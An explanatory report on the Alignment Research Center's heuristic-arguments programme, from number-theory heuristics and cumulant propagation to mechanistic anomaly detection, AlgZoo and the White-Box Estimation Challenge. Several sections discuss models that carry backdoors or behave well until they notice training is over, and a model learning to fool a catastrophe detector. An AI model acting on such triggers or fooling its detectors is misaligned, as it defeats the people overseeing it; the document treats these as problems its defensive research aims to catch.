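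A whole number near *N* has about a 1/ln *N* chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 10,000, that is roughly one in nine. If the primality of *x* and *x* + 2 were independent, both would be prime about one time in 85, so a stretch of 100 numbers there should contain about one pair of twin primes. There should be about *N*/ln² *N* such pairs below *N*, which grows without limit as *N* increases.

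The only step that isn't a proof is the multiplication. It relies on the presumption of independence. In symbols, with E for an average and no known connection between *X* and *Y*,

E[*XY*] ≈ E[*X*] · E[*Y*]

Someone can then point out that if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for all the known connections between the two numbers raises the estimate by about 30%.

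Some corrections are much larger. The same argument gives a 100% probability that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability accounts for chance but not for the possibility that a relevant fact was overlooked.

The cubic case of Fermat's last theorem is subtler. Treating the powers as randomly scattered gives a 2.8% chance that *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ = *c*⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers, and near certainty that *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ has one. In fact the equation in cubes has no solutions, which mathematicians knew centuries before anyone proved the whole theorem. Any solution in cubes would generate larger ones through an algebraic identity, and closer analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

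The method also gives the right answer to a question Leonhard Euler got wrong. In 1769 he conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. The heuristic argument predicts that they do, infinitely often but very rarely, and in 1988 Noam Elkies found an example.

Christiano and colleagues also sampled problems from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of them. They judged which arguments were convincing themselves, so the figure is only a rough guide.

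### What a heuristic estimator has to do

Software can already check formal proofs. It takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts the proof or doesn't. Christiano and colleagues wanted a counterpart for fallible arguments, which they called a heuristic estimator. It takes a formula and any number of heuristic arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. Somebody else has to find the arguments. They asked for six properties, two of which (the fourth and the last) they could state only informally:

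- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- If someone supplies a proof that a quantity can't be negative, its estimate isn't negative.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

One simple estimator that fails always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest values anyone can prove. Suppose *A* and *B* are complicated quantities that are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove more about them than that. The estimator gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2. They should add up to 1, because exactly one combination must be true.

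Christiano and colleagues did not require every new argument to improve an estimate, because even sound arguments can mislead. If three unknown quantities are each +1 or −1, the natural estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if the other two are both −1, the sum is −1 and the original estimate was closer. Someone who selectively reveals terms can push the estimate far from the truth.

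Letting an opponent reveal terms as well doesn't always help. Suppose a third of the terms in a long sum are +2 and the rest are −1, so the average is zero. The debater arguing for a high total can add 2 with each term he reveals, while his opponent can subtract only 1. Christiano and colleagues thought that only badly behaved quantities had this problem. They wrote that if ordinary ones had it too, the whole project would be in question.

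### Two bits and an AND gate

No known estimator has all six properties. The leading candidate in 2022 was one of a family of methods that work through a computation one step at a time. A very small computation shows how these methods differ.

Let *x* and *y* be random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let *z* = *x* AND *y*, and *w* = *z* AND *x*. How often is *w* equal to 1?

For bits, AND is the same as multiplication. Mean propagation keeps only the average of each quantity and treats everything as independent:

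E[*z*] ≈ 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

E[*w*] ≈ E[*z*] · E[*x*] = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8

The first line is right, but the second is wrong because *z* was computed from *x*, and whenever *z* is 1, *x* is also 1.

Covariance propagation also keeps track of how far each pair of quantities moves together. The covariance of *z* and *x* follows from figures the method already has, since a fair bit has a variance of 1/4 and *x* and *y* are unrelated:

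Cov(*z*, *x*) = Cov(*x*, *x*) · E[*y*] + Cov(*y*, *x*) · E[*x*] = 1/4 × 1/2 + 0 = 1/8

Adding this to the earlier estimate gives E[*w*] = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, which is correct because *w* is 1 only when both bits are 1.

Covariances between pairs of variables are not always enough. Let *t* be 1 when *x* and *y* differ. Any two of *x*, *y* and *t* are independent, so all their covariances are zero, and an estimate based only on averages and covariances would be that all three bits are 1 an eighth of the time. This never happens. The difference of −1/8 is the third cumulant of the three bits, the part of their average product that the averages and covariances don't account for. The average is the first cumulant and the covariance is the second. Cumulant propagation extends the method to groups of any size.

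The work grows quickly with the size of the groups. A computation with 1,000 intermediate quantities has 1,000 averages, about 500,000 pairs and about 166 million triples. A heuristic argument lists the cumulants worth tracking, and the method assumes that all the others are zero. In the example, the argument amounts to tracking *z* and *x*.

This shortcut is also where the method breaks. Say that *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, that the covariance of *X* with *Y* is 0.9, and that the covariance of *Y* with *Z* is also 0.9. Nobody has tracked *X* with *Z*, so the method takes that covariance to be zero. Then

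E[(*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

A square can't have a negative average. The sensible guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the result +0.42. For pairs, this kind of repair takes only moderate extra computation. For larger groups, Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that avoided an exponential slowdown. They also rejected replacing negative answers with zero, because it discards information from the calculation and a simple version breaks the rule about sums.

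Cumulant propagation therefore has every property on the list except respect for proofs, the property that makes an estimator a generalisation of a proof checker.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Developers can already get good estimates of what a network does by running it many times and counting the results. ARC later made this sampling the standard that its own estimates had to match. But even where sampling works perfectly, it doesn't show why a network behaves as it does. A thousand good results are stronger evidence than any heuristic argument, and they would look the same if someone had made the network's code unreadable without changing its behavior. Christiano and colleagues wanted to derive estimates from the network's structure, as in a proof, and hoped that these would also explain its behavior.

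They briefly described how this could help with ELK, by telling apart predictions that look the same but come from different mechanisms. ARC's plan for this, mechanistic anomaly detection, has four steps:

1. Collect cases in which people are confident that the model's outputs are good.
2. Find a heuristic explanation of why the model produces those outputs.
3. For each new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for the output.
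4. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

Suppose the diamond's vault has two cameras. In training, the model predicts that each camera will show the diamond 90% of the time, and the two predictions always agree. If they were independent, both cameras would show the diamond only 81% of the time. The explanation has to account for the other nine percentage points, and it can do so with a part of the network that represents the diamond and feeds both predictions. Now suppose that, for a new plan, the model predicts that both cameras will show the diamond, but that part of the network represents it as gone. The alarm goes off because the predictions agree for a different reason than they did in training.

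This works even if nobody understands the explanation, so the network's concepts don't need human names. But without a reporter, people can't learn from the alarm what happened, and an unfamiliar but harmless situation could also set it off. An explanation loose enough to allow for harmless novelty may also allow for a clever theft. And if someone had already tampered with the cameras in some of the trusted cases, tampering would count as normal under the explanation.

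In its 2024 overview, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still considered this the most promising way to use explanations for ELK. It also hoped to catch a model that behaves well only until it notices that training is over, since the bad behaviour would come from a different mechanism. The experiments by groups outside ARC used statistical outliers instead of explanations, so they provide little evidence about whether step 2 is possible.

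### Surprise accounting

To search for good explanations automatically, a computer needs a way to score them. Hilton (2024), in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, described the score ARC was using. He started from the premise that proofs are too strict a standard for neural networks. A proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts of the network, including interactions that don't matter, and these allowances add up.

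ARC had supported a study by Jason Gross and others that tried to prove how accurate a very small network was. They could prove its exact accuracy by checking every input, but that proof was very long. Shorter proofs had to use some understanding of the network, and they gave weaker guarantees. A visitor to ARC then wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network, which estimated the interactions that were hard to analyze instead of assuming the worst about them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the shorter proofs' guarantees.

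Surprise accounting measures how much of a coincidence remains once you have the explanation, and charges for the coincidences in the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of one coin toss. In Hilton's example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations, though its gates look random. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR and not an AND adds one bit. But an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise of each output falls to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

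| Explanation so far | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row is barely better than the second, but it leads to the fourth, which fully explains the circuit's output. The circuit is always true because it joins two halves with "or", and one half is the exact opposite of the other.

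The score also addresses a problem that Christiano and colleagues had raised in 2022. Checking all 256 inputs is a valid proof, but it doesn't explain why every case comes out right. If each case counts as one bit, the exhaustive check scores no better than having no explanation. But for a network that has memorised unrelated facts, a plain table of those facts may be the best possible explanation.

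The framework's weak point is how it assigns bits. Counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate. If the designer could have chosen among four kinds of gate, the same observation would count as two bits. Someone has to decide what the alternatives were, and for the weights of a neural network there is no obvious answer. ARC knew this and called the framework informal, with many details missing.

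ARC nevertheless had a plan for using it. Developers would set up a generic explanation with adjustable parameters and train it to minimise total surprise, much as they train the network itself. ARC expected that developers would have to train the two together, because an explanation needs to reflect how training shaped the network, including any hidden backdoors. The extra training for every model would be part of the alignment tax.

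### Errors that nobody should be able to predict

The other line of work in 2024 tried to add to the list of properties a good estimator should have. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Christiano did his part before he left for the government in April, and the paper came out in October.

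Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, each digit is estimated at 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimated sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If someone then proves that the first digit is 5, the estimate moves to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once all 20 digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

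Now ask the estimator, before it has seen any digits, what it will estimate after seeing the first one. The answer ought to be 90. If it were 91, the estimator would already have a reason to say 91 now. Writing *G*(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of *Y* given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ for a smaller set taken from Π, the rule is

*G*( *G*(*Y* | Π) | Π′ ) = *G*(*Y* | Π′)

The title comes from the same law for averages in probability theory. Christiano and colleagues add a stronger rule, that an estimator's errors shouldn't be predictable from its estimate of anything else either. If its estimates of one quantity were always too low when its estimate of another was high, it could improve its estimates of the first by adding a small fraction of its estimate of the second.

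They found two difficulties with these rules. An estimator could satisfy the first rule by cheating, with a special case for questions about its own output. And a useful estimator would be a complicated program, so working out what it should estimate about itself would be unwieldy.

ARC therefore tried a version that an outsider can test, in which errors have to average out over a known collection of problems. It studied one standard problem, estimating the average product of several quantities that follow a joint bell curve. It proved that computing an accurate estimate of a simple (linear) form is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, and conjectured that no other form would be feasible either. Approximate accuracy is sometimes feasible, but ARC left the general case open. After two years, it had added more requirements but had not found an estimator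 that met the first one.

### The objection to the 2024 overview

The overview arranged ARC's work in a diagram with heuristic explanations at the root. ELK and keeping models aligned on unfamiliar inputs both depended on them. One commenter liked much of the research but thought nothing justified putting heuristic explanations at the root.

The commenter compared ARC with Stephen Wolfram, who believes that his ideas about cellular automata such as the Game of Life will one day describe all of physics. Wolfram could draw a diagram too, with cellular automata at the root and great scientific advances above, but it would not be evidence that cellular automata could lead to those advances.

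The presumption of independence is a way to decide which parts of a system to treat as noise, and the commenter agreed that it was worth studying. But that doesn't mean it can determine which explanation of a neural network is correct. Surprise accounting scores an existing explanation but doesn't show how to find one. ARC also hadn't offered a guess about any realistic network, such as which independence assumptions would capture the random texture of a cat's fur in an image model.

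An ARC researcher called this probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began, and did not claim to rebut it fully. The reply separated four claims about what an explanation should be, and defended them to different degrees:

| Claim | The researcher's position |
|---|---|
| It should be mathematical, not a story told in words | Comfortable defending it |
| It should fit intuitions about information, as in surprise accounting | A promising option |
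| It should build on assumptions of independence | A reasonable best guess, but ARC shouldn't be wedded to it |
| It should satisfy specific formal rules, like those for estimators | Probably too specific; ARC had focused on it too much |

The last row is a considerable concession, because it covers most of the 2022 paper's list and all of the work on iterated expectations.

The researcher favored a mathematical approach partly because interpretability research, which tries to describe in words what the parts of a network do, had rarely beaten simpler methods on practical tasks. This research would also have to fail at some point if AI systems used concepts for which people have no words. And since a simple mathematical procedure produces networks, another might be able to explain them.

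The commenter answered that beating simpler methods is the wrong test for a young science, since by that standard Darwin would have earned no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops. The commenter also thought that the most useful mathematics in physics grew out of observations of real systems, and that ARC was more likely to succeed if it worked the same way. The researcher pointed to ARC's experiments on very small networks as a step in that direction, but these were far too small to settle the argument. The researcher showed that a mathematical theory of explanation would be valuable, but the commenter hadn't really disputed that.

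In *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a writer who had spent about three months at ARC partly retracts a related complaint. The writer had left convinced that ARC was forcing together two separate subjects, logic and statistics, and that examples like the twin primes only happened to involve both, but a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed the writer's mind.

The "no-coincidence principle" won the critic over. It holds that if a circuit does something a random one would almost never do, its structure contains a reason. For example, a circuit might always output 0 because it checks cases of a famous conjecture that happens to be true, and then the reason includes a mathematical truth. Another circuit might scramble its input so thoroughly that some output is very unlikely rather than impossible, and then the reason is statistical. A theory that covers both has to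 combine proof and estimation. The critic still expects any ambitious version of the principle to be false or unprovable, because some reasons depend on a secret key and some truths have no proof.

ARC's overview also lists among the possible obstacles counterexamples to the principle and the possibility that some of a network's weights have no explanation except that they fit an average. A chess program might value a queen at about nine pawns because that figure matched the games it learned from, even though no argument from the rules of chess would produce it. A good theory of explanation would have to handle weights like these, and ARC was still looking for such a theory in 2024.

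## ARC's research from April 2024 to August 2026

ARC kept working on heuristic arguments after Christiano left for the government in April 2024, but its researchers had no benchmark for judging their progress. In 2025 they chose the goal of predicting a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as they could by running the network on random inputs with the same computing power.

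### Backdoors, rare outputs and coincidences

The Alignment Research Center's 2024 paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* formally defines a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on a secret signal. An attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on one input, the trigger, and the same answers almost everywhere else. A defender then receives the altered function and an input, and must say whether the input is the trigger. The set-up imitates a model that behaves well until it sees a sign that training is over.

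The defender can win efficiently if a computer can efficiently learn that kind of function from examples. The defender can't do so for arbitrary programs if cryptographers are right that programs can be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that nobody can learn more from the code than from its outputs. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), the ARC researcher Mike Winer explains that if someone could scramble a neural network's weights in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

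The other 2024 paper, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, tested ways to estimate how often a small language model produces a particular output when that output is too rare for random sampling to measure. One method searched for inputs that cause the output, then corrected its estimate for the bias this introduced. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extended it to the rare cases. Both beat random sampling, but the search method did better. That was mildly disappointing for research on heuristic arguments, because the distribution method was closer to that approach.

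In early 2025 ARC turned the no-coincidence principle, the idea that very unlikely behaviour must have a reason, into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which rearrange strings of bits without losing information. Winer's example of a coincidence is a random reversible circuit that leaves every string unchanged. Even with 4 bits there are 16 strings and about 21 trillion ways to rearrange them, and only one of these changes nothing.

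The conjecture uses a different coincidence. It concerns circuits on strings of 3*n* bits, and whether they turn any string ending in *n* zeros into another string ending in *n* zeros. With *n* = 10, a random rearrangement of the strings should do this about 1,000 times, so a circuit that never does it is extremely unusual. ARC conjectured that there is a fast checking program that accepts every such unusual circuit when given some hint of reasonable length, and rejects at least 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. The hint serves as the explanation. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it would guarantee only that a hint exists, not a way to find one.

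Also in 2025, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a sequence of posts about obstacles to the plan, covering how to find explanations, detect anomalies and estimate the chance of rare events. ARC publicised the posts on its site. Winer thinks that both the posts and ARC's 2024 overview miss much of what ARC now considers central, because ARC turned to sampling later, but he says the first two obstacles remain.

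### Why ARC wants to beat sampling

The new target came with a simple plan for training a safe model. A researcher who had first come to ARC as an intern in 2022 described it in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025:

1. Build a detector that marks each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. It might be a team of language models that investigates anything suspicious.
2. Search for the kinds of input on which the detector goes off most often.
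3. Train the model so that it goes off less often on those inputs, and keep repeating steps 2 and 3.

A model smarter than the detector might learn to fool it. ARC left that problem to mechanistic anomaly detection and worked on estimating how often the detector goes off, which steps 2 and 3 require. If it goes off once in a trillion runs, random sampling will usually give an estimate of zero.

ARC's example shows how knowledge of the structure could help. Suppose the detector goes off only when three conditions hold at once, each has a chance of one in a million, and the three are independent. The joint probability is

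10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating this probability by running the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the system's structure can estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately, with about a million samples each, or 3 million in all, and multiply the results.

These figures are rough, since a million samples will contain no example of a one-in-a-million event 37% of the time. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take 100 million samples per condition, which is still negligible next to 10¹⁸. An error about the structure would matter far more. If the other two conditions held in just one in a thousand of the cases where the first did, the joint probability would be about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate.

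ARC doesn't expect people to understand the structure of a real network. An explanation may be as large as the network and just as unreadable, provided an algorithm can use it to produce the estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture is that an algorithm of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. Let *M* be a network with a fixed set of weights, and suppose someone wants its average output over random inputs. The matching sampling principle says that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every set of weights there is a piece of advice no longer than the order of the weights themselves, such that for any tolerance *ε*:

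- the estimator takes no more time than the order of 1/*ε*² runs of *M*
- (estimate − true average)² ≤ *ε*² × variance of *M*'s output
- the estimate is mechanistic

Random sampling meets the first two conditions, since averaging 1/*ε*² random runs takes the stated time and has the stated expected squared error. With *ε* = 0.01, for example, the estimator may take as long as 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its variance is 0.25, so the estimate may be off by about 0.005.

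The third condition rules out sampling, in the sense of assuming that untried inputs behave like tried ones. Suppose a circuit takes 10 bits, so it has 1,024 possible inputs, and the advice gives no reason to expect any output but 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to output 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it has no basis for assuming that the other 924 inputs also give 1. If the circuit does always output 1, there should be a short explanation of why, and with that explanation as advice the estimator can output 1. It may still pick inputs at random, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

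ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic." Its researchers say their opinions about what counts are strong enough to guide their work, but two people could still disagree about whether a given algorithm satisfies the principle.

As stated so far, the principle also has a loophole, since the advice could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by splitting the input into two parts, a context *c* and the rest, *x*. The estimator now has to give the average over *x* for a context chosen at random, and the advice can't depend on which context comes up. The error only has to be small on average over contexts:

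average over *c* of (estimate − true average for *c*)² ≤ *ε*² × average over *c* of the variance for *c*

#### Why it might be true

ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that should output 1 half the time but does so only 49% of the time. Running it on about 10,000 random inputs would reveal the difference. ARC argues that the gap is too large to be chance, so something in the circuit's structure must cause it, and suggests two possible causes.

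Several gates may reuse the same input bits, so their outputs are correlated. The advice can include this fact, and the estimator can use it to correct its estimate without running the circuit. In another case, the output may depend on only 10 of the input bits, and the circuit may output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no structural reason. The advice can list those 10 bits, and the estimator can then try all 1,024 combinations.

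In the second case, an estimator with time for only 512 runs would check half the combinations and assume the rest split evenly. Its squared error would be somewhat smaller than the sampler's but of the same order, so ARC claims only to match sampling in general. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

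That hope matters more than the principle. For the earlier probability of 10⁻¹⁸, an estimator with time for a million runs is allowed a squared error of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 10⁻²⁴. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, well within that limit. So the principle could be true and still be useless for the very rare events that ARC most wants to measure.

#### Finding the advice

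Under the principle, good advice exists. To make the principle useful, ARC added a "train and explain" version, in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and builds up the advice as the weights change. The algorithm has access to the whole training process and takes at most on the order of the training time.

If explaining a model takes as many resources as training it, the alignment tax is 100%. ARC considers this a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe, but it would not meet Christiano's earlier standard, under which the extra resources should shrink towards zero as a share of the total.

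### Problems with random ingredients

ARC started with problems that have no trained structure to explain. The first was to find what fraction of a ball's surface remains after *k* random flat cuts through its centre, keeping one side each time. Each cut alone keeps half the surface, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/2ᵏ, but the true answer depends on the angles between the cuts. This is equivalent to finding how often a one-layer network outputs only zeros.

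ARC's method handles one cut at a time. After each cut, it replaces the exact description of what is left with the best polynomial approximation of limited degree, and after the last it computes the polynomial's average exactly. The maximum degree *d* is the largest for which *n*ᵈ ≤ 1/*ε*², where *n* is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, when 1/*ε*² is a million samples, *d* is 3. Computing the approximation in the obvious way would take time proportional to 1/*ε*⁴, far longer than sampling, and most of the difficulty was in reducing this to 1/*ε*².

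A point survives only if it passes every cut, so if a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the result is a product of *k* random quantities. In 2026 ARC published a more general method for such products. It covers the chance that a random logical formula is true, and also the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers, when the grid is filled at random with 1 and −1.

The main result of 2026 concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights without running the network. It uses cumulant propagation, the 2022 method that passes averages, covariances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer.

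For a network with *n* units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach a squared error of about *ε*². ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*², which makes it about 1,000 times faster, up to a constant factor, for a network 1,000 units wide. The proof applies at a fixed depth, for large enough widths, and when the algorithm is compared with sampling that uses at least about *n*² samples.

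In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as *N* samples require, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%. If an event has a probability of 10⁻⁸, a million samples have a 99% chance of containing no instance of it.

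ARC also used its estimate to train a small network to copy a larger one. It adjusted the small network's weights to lower the estimated difference between the two, without showing either network any examples. This didn't beat ordinary training, but it showed that the approach can work. In principle, a similar method could make a model avoid a disaster that never occurred during training, because the estimate would include the disaster's probability.

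ARC measured efficiency by counting arithmetic operations and hadn't tuned the code for the hardware, so the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling. They also perform worse on deeper networks, and how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width is still an open problem.

ARC describes the result as the base case of a proof by induction, in which the inductive step, training, is still to be done. It attributes some of the progress to its new target of beating sampling. The broad algorithm was four years old, but the researchers found the details that made it accurate only once they were working toward that target.

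### AlgZoo

ARC has also studied trained networks, which, unlike random ones, have learned structure to explain. Its *AlgZoo*, from 2026, is a collection of networks trained on simple tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, compared with billions in language models. The largest that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next largest it worked hard on has 432, and ARC failed to understand it.

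The networks that ARC studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest:

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | What ARC could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | About one error in 13,000 | Nearly everything |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Enough to roughly match sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | The role of some neurons, but not the accuracy |

For two numbers, the network compares *a*₀*x*₀ with *a*₁*x*₁, where the coefficients depend on which region of the plane the pair falls in. In most regions the comparison is always correct. In two regions the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network errs when the two numbers are almost the same. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach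 the same precision.

ARC then scored the explanation by surprise accounting, which gave a total of about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of parameters, 4 for comparing coefficients in four regions, and about 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied, and considers the network fully understood.

The method checked every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For lists of three numbers, ARC could still use it with the help of approximate symmetries. For lists of ten, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest when one particular number is left out. ARC then built its own network on this principle, and it was right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one. But ARC could explain only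 5 of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons, and it couldn't use what it knew to estimate that network's accuracy.

ARC can design a better network than the 432-parameter one it can't explain. It challenged other researchers to estimate that network's accuracy as well as sampling does, and would regard a solution as a major breakthrough.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC also offered prize money for improvements to its algorithms for random MLPs, in a contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests. Any method was allowed, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling. The warm-up round opened on 28 May 2026. According to AIcrowd, the computing budget counted arithmetic operations instead of time, so faster hardware gave no advantage. The ranking multiplied each entry's error by the share of the budget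 it used, which rewarded methods that needed less computation. The multiplier had a minimum, so that inaccurate methods couldn't dominate by using very little computation.

ARC had announced that the White-Box Estimation Challenge would use networks 256 units wide with 8 layers. By the time Phase 1 opened in June, with $50,000 in prizes, the networks had 32 layers (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*).

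The organisers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods in Phase 1 had tended to be variations of sampling. They were still testing the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks and hadn't announced winners.

*predicting a network without running*, by jamesrahenry, who finished 133rd of 311 on the public ranking, gives the most detailed picture. The leading samplers chose their inputs systematically rather than at random. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the input's direction matters, and several teams ran the network on the same 66,048 directions, spread very evenly over a sphere. One entrant proved that, in the theoretical limit of very wide networks, no other fixed set of that size, averaged with positive weights, could do more than 0.023% better.

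Another team measured how well ARC's type of method could possibly do by replacing the approximations in the standard formula with exact values. Even then, the method would have come only about fifth. The public ranking was also unreliable for a while, until the organisers removed two top entries whose scores were about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain.

Some entrants did improve on cumulant propagation. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a digest of the entrants' write-ups on the contest's forum, describes a formula by Team Puffi that cut the error after 32 layers by 77% compared with a standard version of the method. Its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread samples.

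In Phase 1, an intense two-month search with money on offer did not find the mechanistic method that ARC expected to exist. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which concerns plain random sampling, a weaker baseline than the one the teams built. ARC's proof also did not cover networks so deep for their width.

For Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers put up another $100,000 and made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to help methods like ARC's. The change had the intended effect. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, an entrant ranked about tenth, reported a score about 200 times better than pure sampling. His raw error was about 180 times smaller than that of a simpler formula ARC had supplied as a starting point.

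ARC's published algorithm would have used 3.7 times the permitted computation at this size, so 504aldo had to reduce it. He stored the three-way correlations in a compressed form, and found that he could reconstruct the relevant part of the four-way correlations from the covariances with a single number per layer, though nobody knows why one number is enough. He fitted these numbers to eight of the public networks, and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote all his code under his direction. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models, so it may value such an entry less than its rank suggests.

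The Phase 2 figures are an entrant's own, reported while the contest was still running. They confirm ARC's earlier finding that its kind of method wins on wide networks that aren't too deep. The contest added a version of the method that needs much less computation, with code published for anyone to use, and a list of 25 ideas that failed.

### What ARC hasn't done

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer lists what ARC would need to align a real system and describes its progress on each item. The views are his own, not ARC's.

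| Ingredient | State in June 2026, by Winer's account |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match sampling | Several, including the one for wide random networks |
| A way to turn a trained network's structure into advice | No non-trivial case that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real inputs | Very little concrete work, though the questions are now well defined |
| A definition of the behaviour to reward | The most neglected part |
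| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | On the back burner |

The second row covers the step from random networks to trained ones. ARC's algorithms rely on the assumption that low-order correlations matter most, but in a trained network certain high-order correlations may matter more. The estimator would need advice, updated at every training step, about which correlations to track. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on one narrow case, a network with a single very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights had been trained, but it had no complete solution.

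Winer's best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, learned entirely by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, plus the random numbers used, completely describes it. That description is useless for quick estimates because using it would require repeating the training. Winer suggests a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. He calls these thoughts half-baked and says that continued failure to find good small examples would be a "huge red flag."

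Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how many people will ask it for help with homework and how many for relationship advice, so this has to be measured. ARC is willing to learn about the world by sampling, on the grounds that nature hasn't been optimised to fool anyone and a trained model may have been. In a simple case, if the inputs are known to follow a bell curve but its centre is unknown, researchers can estimate the centre from samples and then calculate the model's average output from the curve. This makes better use of the samples than running the model on each of them.

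Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) matters most for Christiano's earlier proposals because it linked heuristic arguments to eliciting latent knowledge. Winer writes, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work." He doesn't think anyone else at ARC can explain it either, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

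ARC's 2025 training plan estimates how often a detector will go off. If the model has learned to fool the detector, the estimate can be accurate and close to zero while the model does serious harm. ARC intended to add a second alarm for outputs that pass the detector for an unusual reason, and to train the model to set off neither. Winer marks this second alarm as optional, but the plan depends on it. Without it, a better estimator only trains the model more efficiently to satisfy the detector, which is the problem Christiano's diamond example described in 2021.

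### How far the work depended on Christiano

ARC's staff did more than finish the work Christiano had left behind. He did not write the post that introduced the matching sampling principle, and ARC does not list him among the contributors to AlgZoo. In the 2022 paper he led, the goal was an estimator that satisfied a list of formal rules. ARC's researchers largely replaced that list with the matching sampling principle, which sets a measurable target.

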